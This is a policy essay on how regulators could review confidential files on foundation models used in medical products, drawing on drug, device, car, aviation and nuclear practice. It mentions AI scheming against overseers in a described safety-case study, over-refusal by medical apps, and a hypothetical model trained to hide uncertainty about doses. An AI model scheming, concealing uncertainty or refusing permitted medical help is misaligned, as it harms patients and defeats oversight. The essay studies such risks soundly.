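| Development controls, such as release checks and change records | Yes, for versions made under them | The developer follows the same process whoever buys the model |
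| Known failures | As a list of things to test | The same fault may be common in one product and rare in another |
| Task performance | Mostly no | It depends on the deployer's instructions, records, tools and users |
| Refusal rates | Mostly no | They depend on who is asking, what they ask for and how the deployer set up the model |

Refusal rates vary greatly with the request, so they are not a general measure of safety. Nakao and Takemoto found that the 72 models they tested were more likely to follow plausible instructions, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than openly destructive ones. A high refusal rate can also be bad. According to Innolitics, the FDA would count excessive refusals by a device as a failure. An app that would not tell a patient how to treat dangerously low blood sugar could be as harmful as one that gave the wrong dose.

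The evidence that carries over best is also the least informative about whether a particular product is safe. A developer can have excellent security and careful release checks and still produce a model that calculates insulin doses badly. This evidence is more like a factory inspection than a test of the factory's product.

The device master file program covers facilities and processes as well as components, so a developer could file one account of its security and development controls for all its models. It could then add a shorter part for each version, describing the training data, known failures and test conditions. Its letter of authorization could name the version the deployer uses, so reviewers would not mistake evidence about one version for evidence about another.

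## Whether a safety case can rest on evidence the deployer has not seen

Even if the letter of authorization names the right version of a model, the deployer still has to argue that its own product is safe, and part of that argument would rest on a file it cannot read. Car and aircraft makers have faced this problem with software from suppliers that may not want to reveal everything about it. These industries have worked out what the supplier has to tell the customer and what the customer has to check.

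### Citing an argument that someone else wrote

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this app sends people with medical emergencies to urgent care". An argument then divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each of them. The main claim is about a particular use, but a foundation model has no single use, so a file about the model can support only part of a deployer's case.

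Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language in which boxes connected by lines hold the claims, the evidence, and the context and assumptions behind each claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) allows engineers to divide a large diagram into modules, which different companies can write.

To use a claim from another company's module, the deployer would add an "away goal" in GSN. This is a box that repeats the claim word for word and names the module it comes from, where the supporting argument stays. By connecting the box to its own argument, the deployer asserts that the conditions the claim depends on are consistent with those of its own product.

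GSN lets a supplier hide its argument and publish only an interface, which lists the claims that others may cite. SCSC mentions protecting intellectual property as one reason to do this. But for each claim it publishes, the supplier should also publish all the relevant context and assumptions, including any that come from higher up in the hidden argument.

The company that cites the module makes four checks:

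1. The supplier's claim matches the one the company needs to support.
2. The conditions behind the two claims are compatible.
3. The cited items exist in the other module.
4. Together they are enough to support the company's claim.

SCSC gives an example that fails the second check. A company needs a claim to hold seven days a week, but its supplier's claim covers only Monday to Friday. Even excellent evidence for the supplier's claim would not support the company's claim.

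Differences in wording can cause similar trouble. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that some of the words in an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks were hard to interpret, and suggests developing standard terms and templates. If a medical model told a patient with signs of a stroke to see a doctor this week, one company might count that as a missed emergency and another as a successful referral.

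*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) derives the modules from contracts between components, so that engineers can assure each component without knowing about the others. In each contract, the supplier guarantees certain behavior as long as certain assumptions hold. The structure can be the same in every industry, but checking that the contracts are complete takes knowledge of the field. For example, someone checking the contract for a medical model has to notice that the guarantee depends on patients with chest pain calling it chest pain.

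### Components for a product the supplier does not know

In the car industry, a "safety element out of context" is a component that a supplier develops without knowing which car it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, describes how this works for software under ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions in cars' electronic systems. The supplier makes assumptions about the safety requirements the component will have to meet and the conditions the car will provide. It then writes a safety case showing that the component meets the assumed requirements, and lists all the assumptions in a safety manual for the customer, known as the integrator.

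The integrator has to confirm that the assumed requirements match its own and that its car meets every assumption of use. If the car does not, the integrator must add safety measures or choose another component. ZVEI warns that the manual may also call for tests after integration, and that customers can easily overlook them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual for its chips, requires the integrator to verify and fulfill all assumptions of use.

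A model can miss a medical emergency without malfunctioning, because the task may be beyond its abilities. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards in cars. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) applies it to a trajectory planner, software that plots a self-driving car's path over the next six seconds. The paper's assumptions include German autobahns, no pedestrians, temperatures between −20°C and 50°C, and fully accurate map data.

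The paper then identifies situations in which the planner could fail. On a stretch with no speed limit, for example, the car might be going too fast to stop for a stationary line of traffic just beyond the planner's range. The planner also does not account for the lane that drivers open for ambulances in a traffic jam. A car maker could address the first problem by limiting the car's speed, without seeing any of the planner's code.

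The comparison with cars has limits. ISO 26262 grades how rigorously a supplier has worked, so an integrator knows how far it can rely on a component, but foundation models have no such agreed scale. Under ISO 26262, integrators should also deal with functions their car does not need, for instance by making sure they stay inactive. A general-purpose model has a vast number of unneeded functions, and a deployer cannot remove them and can only try to keep patients from triggering them.

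Disclosure in aviation is much fuller by default. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the US Federal Aviation Administration still lists as active guidance, covers software that a supplier wants to sell for use in several aircraft systems. The supplier gives its customer the source code, design description and test results, unless the companies use an escrow arrangement instead.

The supplier also writes the FAA a short data sheet, which the customer may attach to the agency's acceptance letter. It summarizes the component's functions, limitations, configuration and assumptions, and its open problem reports, which describe known faults the supplier has not yet fixed. It is probably the best existing pattern for the open part of a file on an AI model.

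For each objective in the aviation software standard, the supplier states whether its evidence should earn full credit, partial credit or none, and what the customer must still do. A customer that does not meet the supplier's assumptions gets no credit. The FAA accepts a component only as part of a product, and acceptance for one project does not guarantee acceptance for the next.

### An AI safety case that did not transfer

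*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reuse an AI developer's safety case as a car maker would use a supplier's. The researchers invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted its programmers to use a coding agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers.

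Barrett and colleagues identified three obstacles to using DeepMind's case. First, it concerned use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, and "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Second, it covered only severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. Third, DeepMind and outside reviewers had raised objections that remained unresolved. For example, the human results DeepMind used for comparison in its stealth tests were noisy, and the comparison reversed on two of the five tasks.

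RobotCorp's team ended up designing its own controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering more evidence. The exercise was a role-play about one safety case, so it shows how reuse can fail but not how often it would.

The team could find all three problems because DeepMind had published its argument. If the case had been in a closed file with a GSN interface, RobotCorp would still have learned that the claim covered only Google's internal use and only severe harm, because both are conditions of the claim. But RobotCorp might not have learned about the unresolved objections. The interface would also need something like the FAA's open problem reports to reveal the objections.

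Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply component safety cases for customers to build on. These would state the conditions of use, how the model can fail, and which configuration the test results apply to. In RobotCorp's case, even a move from Gemini 2.5 to a version 2.6 would have required new validation before the agent could add code to the company's products again.

### An invented example: the triage assistant

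Suppose a deployer offers a triage app that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether they need urgent care. It handles 2 million conversations a year, of which 1 in 1,000, or 2,000, involve an emergency. According to the closed file on the underlying model, it missed 30 of 1,500 test emergencies, or 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 2.8 percent. The developer lets the deployer cite the 2 percent figure but not see the test.

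The deployer has added its own check, a program that scans each conversation for signs of danger and alerts a nurse. In general testing, the check caught 90 percent of the emergencies that models had missed. The deployer estimates the number of emergencies that both the model and the check will miss as follows:

missed emergencies = conversations × emergency rate × model miss rate × share the check fails to catch

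2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 4 a year

The formula is correct only if the last number is accurate for this model's misses. Suppose the check looks for plain phrases such as "chest pain". It catches every miss that contains such a phrase, but only one in ten misses where the patient describes the problem indirectly, perhaps as "a weight sitting on me". The general testing included 90 misses, 80 with plain wording and 10 with indirect wording. The check caught 81 of them, or 90 percent.

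This model already handles plain wording well, so only 10 of the 30 misses in the closed file are plainly worded, and the other 20 are indirect. The check would catch 12 of the 30, or 40 percent. The estimate therefore rises to 24 missed emergencies a year, although neither company has reported a false number.

The 2 percent figure may also be wrong for this deployer. The developer tested the model on cases about adults under 65 who were fluent in English. Many of the deployer's patients are older or write in a second language, and the model misses 5 percent of their emergencies. With a check that catches 40 percent, the estimate becomes 60.

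| Share of misses the check catches | Missed emergencies a year if the model misses 2% | Missed emergencies a year if the model misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 24 | 60 |
| None | 40 | 100 |

The interval in the closed file reflects little of this range. It accounts only for chance variation among the 1,500 test cases, which could put the first estimate anywhere from about 3 to 6.

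The deployer could find both problems by testing. Suppose it wrote 400 realistic emergencies in the words its own patients use. If the model missed 20 of them, the 95 percent interval for its miss rate would be about 3.3 to 7.6 percent, which excludes 2 percent. If the check then caught 8 of the 20, the interval for its catch rate would be about 22 to 61 percent, below 90 percent. But the deployer would have to know to write cases of this kind. If it instead asked doctors to write 400 cases in clear medical English, it might get results much like the developer's and conclude that 4 a year was right.

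### The minimum open part

Barrett and colleagues offer a test that helps decide what the deployer needs to know. They ask decision-makers to keep a register of everything they do not understand about a safety case and to record whether the decision depends on each item. Decision-makers can accept a gap if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they must fill the gap, give a good reason for relying on someone else's understanding, or not go ahead.

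To choose among the estimates in the table, the deployer of the triage assistant needs to know whom the developer tested the model on and what the cases it missed had in common, but not the model's architecture or training code. An open part that gives the deployer enough information to make this choice needs at least six items.

| Item | What the triage deployer might read | What could go wrong without it |
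|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, settings and standing instructions used in the test | The 2% could describe a different model from the one patients use |
| Test population | Cases about adults under 65, in fluent English, with a definition of a missed emergency | The deployer uses 2% when 5% applies |
| Kinds of failure | 20 of the 30 misses involved indirect descriptions | The deployer expects its check to catch 90% when it will catch 40% |
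| Assumptions of use | The app asks follow-up questions before giving advice | The deployer removes the questions to save time, and the model misses more |
| Known limits | No tests on children; medical graders disagreed about some cases | The deployer offers the app to parents, or treats a disputed result as settled |
| Change terms | How much notice the developer gives and how long the old version stays available | The estimate stops being valid and the deployer finds out late |

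None of the six items requires the developer to reveal how it made the model. The kinds of failure may be the most sensitive item, since competitors could advertise them and attackers exploit them. The developer could give categories and counts, and keep the conversations in the closed part. It should keep the test questions there too, so that they do not end up in the training data of later models.

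The FDA's proposal does not require an open part, but a developer could still provide one under a confidentiality contract.

If the developer leaves out an item, the deployer can follow the aviation practice and claim no credit for what it cannot show. If it isn't told the kinds of failure, it has no good evidence that its check catches any of this model's misses, so it should assume 40 missed emergencies a year instead of 4. If it isn't given a description of the test population, it should not rely on the 2 percent figure and would have to measure the miss rate itself. If the deployer finds 40 missed emergencies a year unacceptable, it has a strong reason to press the developer for the missing item or buy a different model.

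### What only the regulator could notice

The open part of a file can be accurate and still omit a fact the deployer needs. The developer might sort the triage model's 30 misses by condition, such as heart attack, stroke and sepsis. It would have no reason to sort them by wording, because it does not know that the deployer's check looks for particular phrases. The deployer would therefore find nothing worrying in the list.

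A reviewer with both files could run the check on the 30 conversations and find that it caught only 12, without knowing much about AI. The developer has the conversations and the deployer has the check, so neither could do this alone.

The reviewer could also find data contamination that the deployer had no way to discover, such as test cases taken from a nursing textbook that the closed file lists among the model's training sources.

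Both companies might also have used the same flawed data. Suppose the deployer trained its check on a commercial set of labeled conversations, and the developer used the same set to teach its model about emergencies. If the labelers often overlooked sepsis, the model and the check would both tend to miss it, even though they would look like independent safeguards in the deployer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues identified a similar weakness in RobotCorp's case, which assumed that four properties of the system would together be enough for safety. That assumption is wrong if one failure can defeat all four, and they marked this possibility as an unresolved doubt of high severity.

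The reviewer would then have to get the problem fixed without revealing the developer's secrets. It could often do this by asking the deployer to run another test. If the reviewer asked the deployer to try the check on indirectly worded emergencies, the deployer could find and correct the fault while learning little about the closed file except that such wording matters. For the textbook, the reviewer could ask for results on newly written cases.

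### Who answers for the combined claim

The deployer's top claim might be that the assistant misses no more than 4 emergencies a year. The developer has not seen the check or the patients, and the deployer has not seen the model's test. Existing rules still hold the company that assembles the product responsible for a claim like this. ZVEI makes the integrator responsible for ensuring that the supplier's software and its own do not together violate the car's safety goals. The FAA requires the applicant to show that all components of its system comply, including reusable ones. The FDA's idea for foundation models would also leave the deployer responsible.

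This is reasonable for everything the deployer controls, since the deployer chose the patients, designed the check and can switch the app off. It is much less reasonable if the developer's open part is wrong. SCSC's standard makes a module's author responsible for ensuring that the published interface accurately represents the module's contents, and the same rule would suit a model developer.

The two companies could therefore sign separate statements. The developer would state that the open part is accurate and includes every failure pattern it knows of that is relevant to the listed uses. The deployer would state that its app will miss no more than a given number of emergencies if the open part is accurate. The regulator would compare the open part with the closed part and check that the two companies' evidence fits together.

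Suppose the triage assistant goes on sale with an estimate of 4 misses and turns out to miss 24. The deployer is at fault if the open part of the file mentioned indirect wording and the deployer never tested its check on such wording. The developer is at fault if it knew about the pattern and left it out. If the developer sorted the misses only by medical condition and nobody noticed the pattern, it may be hard to blame either company, but the deployer would still have to fix or withdraw the app because it offers the app to patients.

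The developer could abuse this division by writing assumptions of use that no customer can realistically meet, such as a requirement that a clinician review every answer. Reviewing 2 million conversations a year at three minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time clinicians. A deployer that accepted the condition and ignored it would take the blame for any harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) raises a related concern about the safety tests it proposes for companies that build applications on language models. The tests are meant only to complement model developers' own, but they could shift the burden of evaluation away from those developers. A regulator could reduce the risk of unrealistic assumptions by asking the deployer to show how it meets each one.

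The deployer's managers also need a good reason to rely on evidence they have not seen. Barrett and colleagues call this "warranted deference" and think it will be common in large organizations, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. They leave open what would justify such a chain. They add that deference cannot settle whether a new kind of control works when there is no established practice to defer to. With a closed file, the deployer's managers would have to rely on people outside the company, because only the developer and the regulator would have read the evidence. The deployer would also have to write its safety case before the regulator had compared the two files.

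After the app goes on sale, the deployer can test the combined claim directly, without seeing the closed file. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests studying how to update confidence in a safety case using performance after deployment. If the triage assistant misses 4 emergencies a year on average, the deployer should expect about one in the first three months, with less than a 0.5% chance of five or more. If it misses 60 a year, the deployer should expect about 15. However, the app doesn't record what happens to patients after the conversation ends. To count the misses, the deployer would have to follow up with patients or get reports from hospitals. It would also need to send the cases to the developer, which could compare them with the misses in its closed file.

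## Whether regulators catch what applicants cannot see

When a deployer cannot read the file on its supplier's model, it has to trust the regulator's reviewers to notice anything in the file that would make its product unsafe. Drug regulators have reviewed confidential supplier files for decades and often find them incomplete. They have also missed serious faults, including a probable carcinogen that contaminated a common blood pressure drug for about six years.

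### How often drug master files fall short

The length of the FDA drug center's published list of master files is a poor guide to how many files drug makers rely on, because a supplier can submit a file before it has any customers. Fee payments are a better guide, because the holder of an active-ingredient file owes a fee when it first authorizes a generic drug maker to cite the file, according to GMP News' *FDA publishes current list of Drug Master Files (Type II)*. The FDA's *GDUFA Type II API DMF Payment Receipts Report* lists 385 payments in fiscal year 2023, 264 in 2024 and 374 in 2025, so an average of about 340 more ingredient files come into use for generic drugs each year.

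Many files have failed even the FDA's first check, which is for completeness. An older Gold Sheet article, *FDA Says DMF Filings Held Up by Inadequate Information on Starting Materials*, reports that only 14 percent passed in the first round. According to another older article, Citeline's *Deficient DMFs Jeopardizing Timely Approvals of ANDAs*, an FDA official told an industry workshop that poor master files were delaying many generic drugs. A representative of the generic drug industry replied that the FDA was partly to blame because its standards were unrealistically high. Holders have since had years to learn what the agency wants, so the pass rate may be higher now.

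More recent figures cover whole applications. The FDA approved 17.6 percent of generic drug applications in the first round of review in fiscal year 2024, and the rate has not reached 20 percent since the agency began reporting it in 2018, according to Citeline's *US FDA Generic Drug Approvals, Other Actions Declined As Approval Times Climbed*. About 40 percent are approved by the end of the second round. Depending on the quarter, the average time to full approval was 39 to 42 months, and the median was 26 to just over 29 months.

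It is hard to tell how much of this delay comes from master files. In *Common Quality Major Deficiencies in ANDAs*, Yuan (2025) examined the major problems behind first-round rejections in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 71 percent concerned quality, which covers the active ingredient, the finished tablet and the factory. The other 29 percent mainly concerned whether the generic drug acts in the body like the original. Slides by Murphy (2025), who directs the FDA's generic drugs office, suggest that ingredient problems are not the hardest to fix. Among applications submitted in fiscal year 2018, companies generally resolved major ones by the second or third round, while manufacturing problems were more likely to persist.

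An inadequate master file therefore seems more likely to add a round or two of review than to end an applicant's project. But even one extra round can delay sales by many months, and the applicant cannot read the file that caused the delay.

### What the user fees changed

Congress first let the FDA charge user fees for generic drugs in 2012 and has renewed the program twice. The fees pay for reviewers, and each renewal has come with new commitments from the agency. Under the first renewal, the FDA offered calls so holders could ask reviewers to clarify the problems found in a first review, according to slides by Chia (2019). It also began sending two kinds of letter, one when it first found a file adequate and another when it had no further comments. A holder could show these letters to customers, who would otherwise know little more about the file than its number.

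The third program, which began in October 2022, lets a holder ask the FDA to assess its ingredient file six months before an application arrives. Reviewers normally wait for the application before reading the file, so a gap in the file can delay an application that is otherwise ready.

Few files qualify for early assessment. The FDA's draft guidance *Review of Drug Master Files in Advance of Certain ANDA Submissions* (2022) limits it to files whose substance the agency has not already assessed. The holder must have paid its fee and authorized at least one applicant that has an application number. For a new generic drug, the product must also meet one of five conditions, such as helping with a shortage or losing its last patent protection within a year of the planned submission. In fiscal year 2025, holders made 16 requests, of which the FDA granted 15 and completed 12, according to the FDA's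 *Generic Drugs Program Fiscal Year 2025 Activities Report*. Holders paid the fee for 374 files that year.

Early assessment could be more valuable for foundation models, because one inadequate file might hold up a dozen deployers at once. But only the holder can request it. The FDA encourages holders to coordinate with applicants, which may not help a startup whose supplier is a large company with other priorities.

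User fees and early assessment mostly help reviewers learn sooner what a holder has left out. They do less to reveal dangers the holder has not recognized.

### How NDMA got into valsartan

Valsartan is a blood pressure drug that many companies sell as a generic. The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical supplied the active ingredient for some of these products. The FDA inspected the company's factory and gave its account of what went wrong in a warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018).

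In November 2011, Huahai approved a change to its process that included using a particular solvent. It wanted to make more valsartan from the same materials and lower its costs. It did not consider whether the solvent might break down into something that would produce a toxic impurity.

The FDA removed the solvent's name from the public letter, but European regulators have explained the chemistry. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* (2020), the process leaves behind azide, which can form an explosive acid, so manufacturers destroy it with sodium nitrite. The solvent dimethylformamide can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with the nitrite in acid to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). NDMA causes cancer in animals and probably in people. Each chemical had an ordinary purpose, but the combination was dangerous. Manufacturers could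 prevent the reaction by separating the valsartan from the mixture before destroying the azide.

Huahai could have noticed the impurity in 2012, when it tested batches from a changed process and the charts showed an unidentified peak in the area where NDMA was later found. The company told FDA inspectors that it had known of a peak there and had taken it for noise.

On June 6, 2018, a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in valsartan, apparently after running its own tests for leftover solvent. Huahai identified the substance as NDMA and began notifying its customers. *Incident Management* (O'Donnell, 2019), presented at a European Medicines Agency (EMA) meeting, reports that the agency learned of these notices on June 25 and alerted national regulators the next day. Companies recalled products from pharmacies, and on July 5 the European Commission ordered a formal review.

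Huahai investigated and concluded that only one of its processes was affected. The FDA tested samples and found NDMA in several batches from another process, which did not use the solvent. The agency faulted the company for failing to check whether shared equipment or reused solvent had spread the impurity. In September 2018 it put Huahai on an import alert.

According to the EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), regulators also found NDMA in valsartan from other manufacturers, and related impurities, called nitrosamines, in similar drugs. They later found nitrosamines in unrelated medicines, including the heartburn drug ranitidine. In *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), the EMA said nitrosamines were very unlikely to cause cancer at the levels found in medicines.

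### What regulators and tablet makers could see

In Europe, Huahai had a certificate of suitability for its valsartan from the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM). A certificate is an alternative to a master file. The ingredient maker sends its confidential data to EDQM, which assesses the data once against European quality standards. All drug makers that use the ingredient can then cite the certificate in their applications.

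It is less clear what Huahai told American regulators about the change. The FDA's warning letter does not mention a drug master file, so it doesn't show whether agency reviewers had a description of the new process before 2018. Citeline's *The Quality Lowdown* reported that an FDA inspection report contained hints about why the change may have escaped scrutiny that could have alerted the company and its customers years earlier.

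When European reviewers went back through the paperwork on these drugs, they found that suppliers had seldom identified sodium nitrite, so the reviewers had often lacked an essential fact. Some suppliers had listed it among the raw materials but left it out of the description of the process. Others had introduced it while increasing production. This change could count as minor if the new batches were no more than ten times larger and the specification stayed the same, and regulators might never examine a minor change in depth.

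A reviewer could also have read every page of the file and still missed contamination from reused solvent. The EMA explained in its 2019 report that recovering solvent is not part of the process a manufacturer declares, so authorities do not generally assess it.

Tablet makers usually knew even less. A company relying on a certificate did not need to see how the ingredient was made, and one relying on a European master file saw only the outline of the process in the open part. GMP News' *Nitrosamine contamination* reports that during the 2019 investigation, European regulators told license holders to get information on nitrosamines through their quality agreements with suppliers. The regulators added that license holders would stay responsible for their medicines even where confidentiality kept them from seeing a supplier's file.

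Many license holders were poorly placed to do this. When the EMA asked companies selling candesartan, a related drug, about the risk of contamination, many passed on information from their manufacturers without an assessment of their own. When asked about irbesartan, some companies supplied the full recipe, while others sent only a statement that the drug contained no nitrosamines.

### How far secrecy was to blame

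In a June 2020 report on the lessons of the case, European regulators concluded that the underlying problem was inadequate control of impurities, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Tackling Serious Impurities* (2020). Neither the companies that developed and made these drugs nor the regulators that evaluated them had recognized that nitrosamines might form. The European regulators added that license holders, which usually buy their ingredients from other companies, "may not have sufficient oversight of the manufacturing process". They also found that confidentiality between license holders and suppliers could significantly hamper the scientific evaluation needed.

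The best evidence that secrecy was not the main cause is that Huahai missed the NDMA even though it knew its own recipe and had the test charts. Other companies missed it too. By January 31, 2019, EDQM had suspended certificates for valsartan from seven manufacturers in China, India and Mexico, and four more certificates for related drugs. EDQM had reviewed confidential data on all of these products.

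The chemistry was at least partly foreseeable, though. Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have required going beyond current industry practice. The FDA disagreed, telling the company in a warning letter that common practice may fall short of the legal standard. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that this contradicted an earlier statement by the agency's leaders. The drug companies' association EFPIA took a similar view to the FDA's in its response to the European report, published in the EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020). It wrote that companies had often identified and controlled the risk of nitrosamines in other drugs.

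EFPIA's observation strengthens the case for disclosure. If some drug makers' chemists already knew how nitrosamines form, one of them might have spotted the danger in Huahai's recipe had Huahai shared it. Perhaps dozens of customers would have read it, so they would have had a better chance of catching the problem than a few reviewers. They could still have missed it, because many would have lacked a suitable chemist, and even a good chemist could not have spotted the danger from a recipe that omitted sodium nitrite.

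Confidentiality therefore looks like a secondary cause. It reduced the number of people who might have noticed the problem, and it probably made the later investigation harder. The main failures were that Huahai did not properly assess its process change or investigate an odd test result.

Both failures have close equivalents in AI. A developer might change how it trains a model to save money, see a strange result on one test, and dismiss it as random variation. If its master file contained only a summary of scores, reviewers would never learn about the strange result. They would have a fair chance of catching it only if the file included the detailed results, a list of anomalies the developer had not explained, and a description of every training step, including those the developer thought routine.

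### The dispute over telling customers more

The 2020 report recommended that suppliers tell license holders more about how impurities might form, so that license holders could take full responsibility for their products. It suggested that license holders generate and submit their own information on impurities, whichever confidential route the supplier had used. It also proposed more detailed audits of suppliers and a review of the rules on minor changes.

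Industry commenters disagreed about disclosure. AESGP, which represents makers of nonprescription medicines, feared that certificates would lose their purpose if suppliers had to give information to both EDQM and the license holder. It argued that a license holder has to be able to rely fully on its supplier. EFPIA said it would welcome a regulatory mechanism requiring certificate holders to give license holders additional information.

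Auditing a supplier can also be difficult. AESGP reported that ingredient makers, tired of constant visits, sometimes refused even a two-day audit, restricted access to documents, or made several customers inspect the factory together. Some refused audits by companies that bought too little. In one example, the audit fee was £5,000. A small deployer that asked to audit a major AI developer would probably fare no better.

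By April 2025, European regulators had addressed most of the report's recommendations, according to the EMA. Most directly, companies must now evaluate the risk of nitrosamines in their medicines, test where they find a risk, and fix any problem. Applicants for new medicines must also submit a risk assessment. License holders therefore have to look for this danger even if they cannot read their supplier's file. After finding a fault in one model, an AI regulator could similarly require every deployer with a comparable product to test for it.

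### Reviewing a file before anyone relies on it

The FDA's *Medical Device Sterilization Town Hall* (2024) describes how the agency's device center has tried reviewing sterilization master files before any customer relies on them. About half of sterile medical devices in the United States are sterilized with ethylene oxide, a gas whose emissions the Environmental Protection Agency wants to reduce. Many device makers use the same sterilization companies, so if one of these companies changed its process, each of its customers might have to ask the FDA for permission separately.

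In the FDA's three pilot programs, the sterilization company submits a master file on its new process, and the agency decides whether to accept the file into the program. Unlike ordinary device master files, these must meet specific content requirements, and reviewers from several offices examine them. One pilot covers changes to ethylene oxide sterilization for devices that need premarket approval. Another covers switching such devices to radiation or changing their radiation source. The third covers switching lower-risk devices from ethylene oxide to another method.

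Once the FDA has accepted a file, authorized device makers can rely on it with much less paperwork. The maker of a device with premarket approval may be able to cite the file in a report after making a change, instead of applying for permission first. The maker of a lower-risk device can cite it in internal records without making a new submission. Each maker should still analyze the risks to its own device and run suitable tests before accepting a change.

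A similar program could help with model updates. A developer would file test results for a new version, the FDA would review them once, and deployers could switch after running their own agreed tests. But this review would be harder than reviewing sterilization, because foundation models have no comparable standard for giving safe medical advice. Sterilization has a well-defined goal, and the FDA can check a process against recognized standards, including limits on how much gas remains on the device.

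The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and approves a supplier's analysis. For example, a fuel supplier might submit a topical report on its method for calculating how hot its fuel would get in an accident. The NRC gets the full report, and the public gets a version without the trade secrets. NRC staff question the supplier and write a safety evaluation. If they approve the method, they state what it may be used for and set limits and conditions, such as the fuel designs it covers. A nuclear plant can then cite the approved report in its application, but has to show that it meets every condition. Since NRC staff have already reviewed the method, they can concentrate on whether it fits the plant.

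| System | When the regulator reviews the supplier's evidence | What a customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FDA master file | When an application cites it | Its reviewers can read the file |
| FDA sterilization pilots | Before customers rely on it | It can change its process with less paperwork |
| European certificate | Before customers rely on it | It can cite the certificate for the ingredient's quality |
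| NRC topical report | Usually before plants rely on it | It can cite an approved method if it meets the conditions |

The NRC's approach is much narrower than the proposals to approve whole models before release. An AI regulator taking this approach might approve one claim, such as a model's error rate in converting units, for a named version used in English with its standard instructions. A deployer would know from these conditions exactly what it had to show. The regulator could approve the claim without implying that the model was safe for anything else.

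Advance review takes time, and an AI model may be out of date within months, whereas a nuclear method may stay in use for decades. Such a review can also spread a mistake. EDQM reviewed Huahai's valsartan in advance, and every drug maker that cited the certificate relied on the same incomplete assessment. Separate reviews of each application might also have missed the NDMA, but more reviewers would have had a chance to ask about it.

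### Files that several FDA centers use

A single foundation model could be used in a medical device, in software that monitors a drug's side effects, and in a product that combines a drug with a device. Different FDA centers would review these products, and each center might need the same file. In November 2025, the agency issued draft guidance on where to submit such cross-center master files. For products that are not combinations, it recommended submitting the file to the center that will receive the first application citing it.

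Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Combo products, drug industry groups seek more clarity about cross-center master file* that industry groups wanted the guidance to cover more. The Combination Products Coalition complained that the guidance did not explain what the FDA would do if it found a deficiency. In the coalition's recent experience, the agency sometimes discussed the problem with the holder without telling the applicant, or told the applicant late. The coalition proposed that the FDA notify the applicant within a day and disclose the holder's deadline for responding, without revealing any secrets. It also wanted reviewers to recognize files they had already reviewed, to avoid repeating the work.

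A one-day notice seems a reasonable request. The biologics center's May 2026 procedure calls for telling the applicant that a file is insufficient, but sets no deadline. An applicant that knew of a problem immediately could press its supplier, prepare to use a different one, or warn its investors, all without knowing the secret.

The Bulk Pharmaceutical Task Force, which represents ingredient makers, asked how the FDA would keep track of versions when several centers were reviewing the same file, and how it would settle disputes between centers. These questions would come up often with AI. If the device center were reviewing an insulin app built on the March version of a model while the drug center reviewed software built on the June version, each center would need to know which test results applied. The centers might also reach different conclusions about the same fault.

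### What an AI regulator would need

The valsartan case suggests that regulators need to know how a product can fail as well as what a good file contains. After the contamination, European regulators recommended more training for their assessors to make them more likely to spot potential impurities. For AI, the reviewers would need to include people who have trained large models and know which shortcuts cause problems, as well as clinicians who know which errors would hurt patients. The sterilization pilots are a precedent for using reviewers from several offices.

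A regulator can also compare confidential files from competitors, which no single company can do. After the NDMA alert, EDQM reviewed the chemistry behind a large number of similar drugs to find other processes that might produce the impurity. O'Donnell called this work pivotal to regulators' decisions about which products to take off the market. If an AI regulator found that one developer's training method had taught a model to hide uncertainty about doses, it could search the other developers' files for the same method, while a deployer with a confidentiality contract could ask only its own supplier.

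Expert readers would not be enough, since a file contains only what the developer found and chose to report. The FDA tested samples itself and discovered that Huahai's investigation was wrong. European laboratories also developed their own tests, and published three methods in September 2018 so that companies' results could be compared. An AI regulator would similarly need access to the exact version of a model that deployers use, enough computing power to run thousands of conversations, and permission to run tests the developer had not. It should have this access after a product goes on sale, when reports of harm may point to a fault nobody had thought to test for. If the regulator published its test methods, deployers could check their own products, but it would need to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

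Finally, the regulator must be able to find every deployer when a file turns out to be wrong. European regulators struggled with this in 2018. O'Donnell reported that they had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines. Companies could not readily say which batches of tablets contained which batches of the ingredient, and imports between European countries complicated the search. When regulators later proposed better records, AESGP asked that only authorities have access to the whole database, because supply chains are commercially sensitive.

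The FDA's device center could face a similar problem with foundation models. Letters of authorization for device master files go into customers' submissions and not into the file itself, so staff might have to search the submissions to find everyone who relied on a faulty file. It would be better to keep an index from the start that records every product citing a file and the model version it uses. Each deployer would have to update its entry whenever it changed versions.

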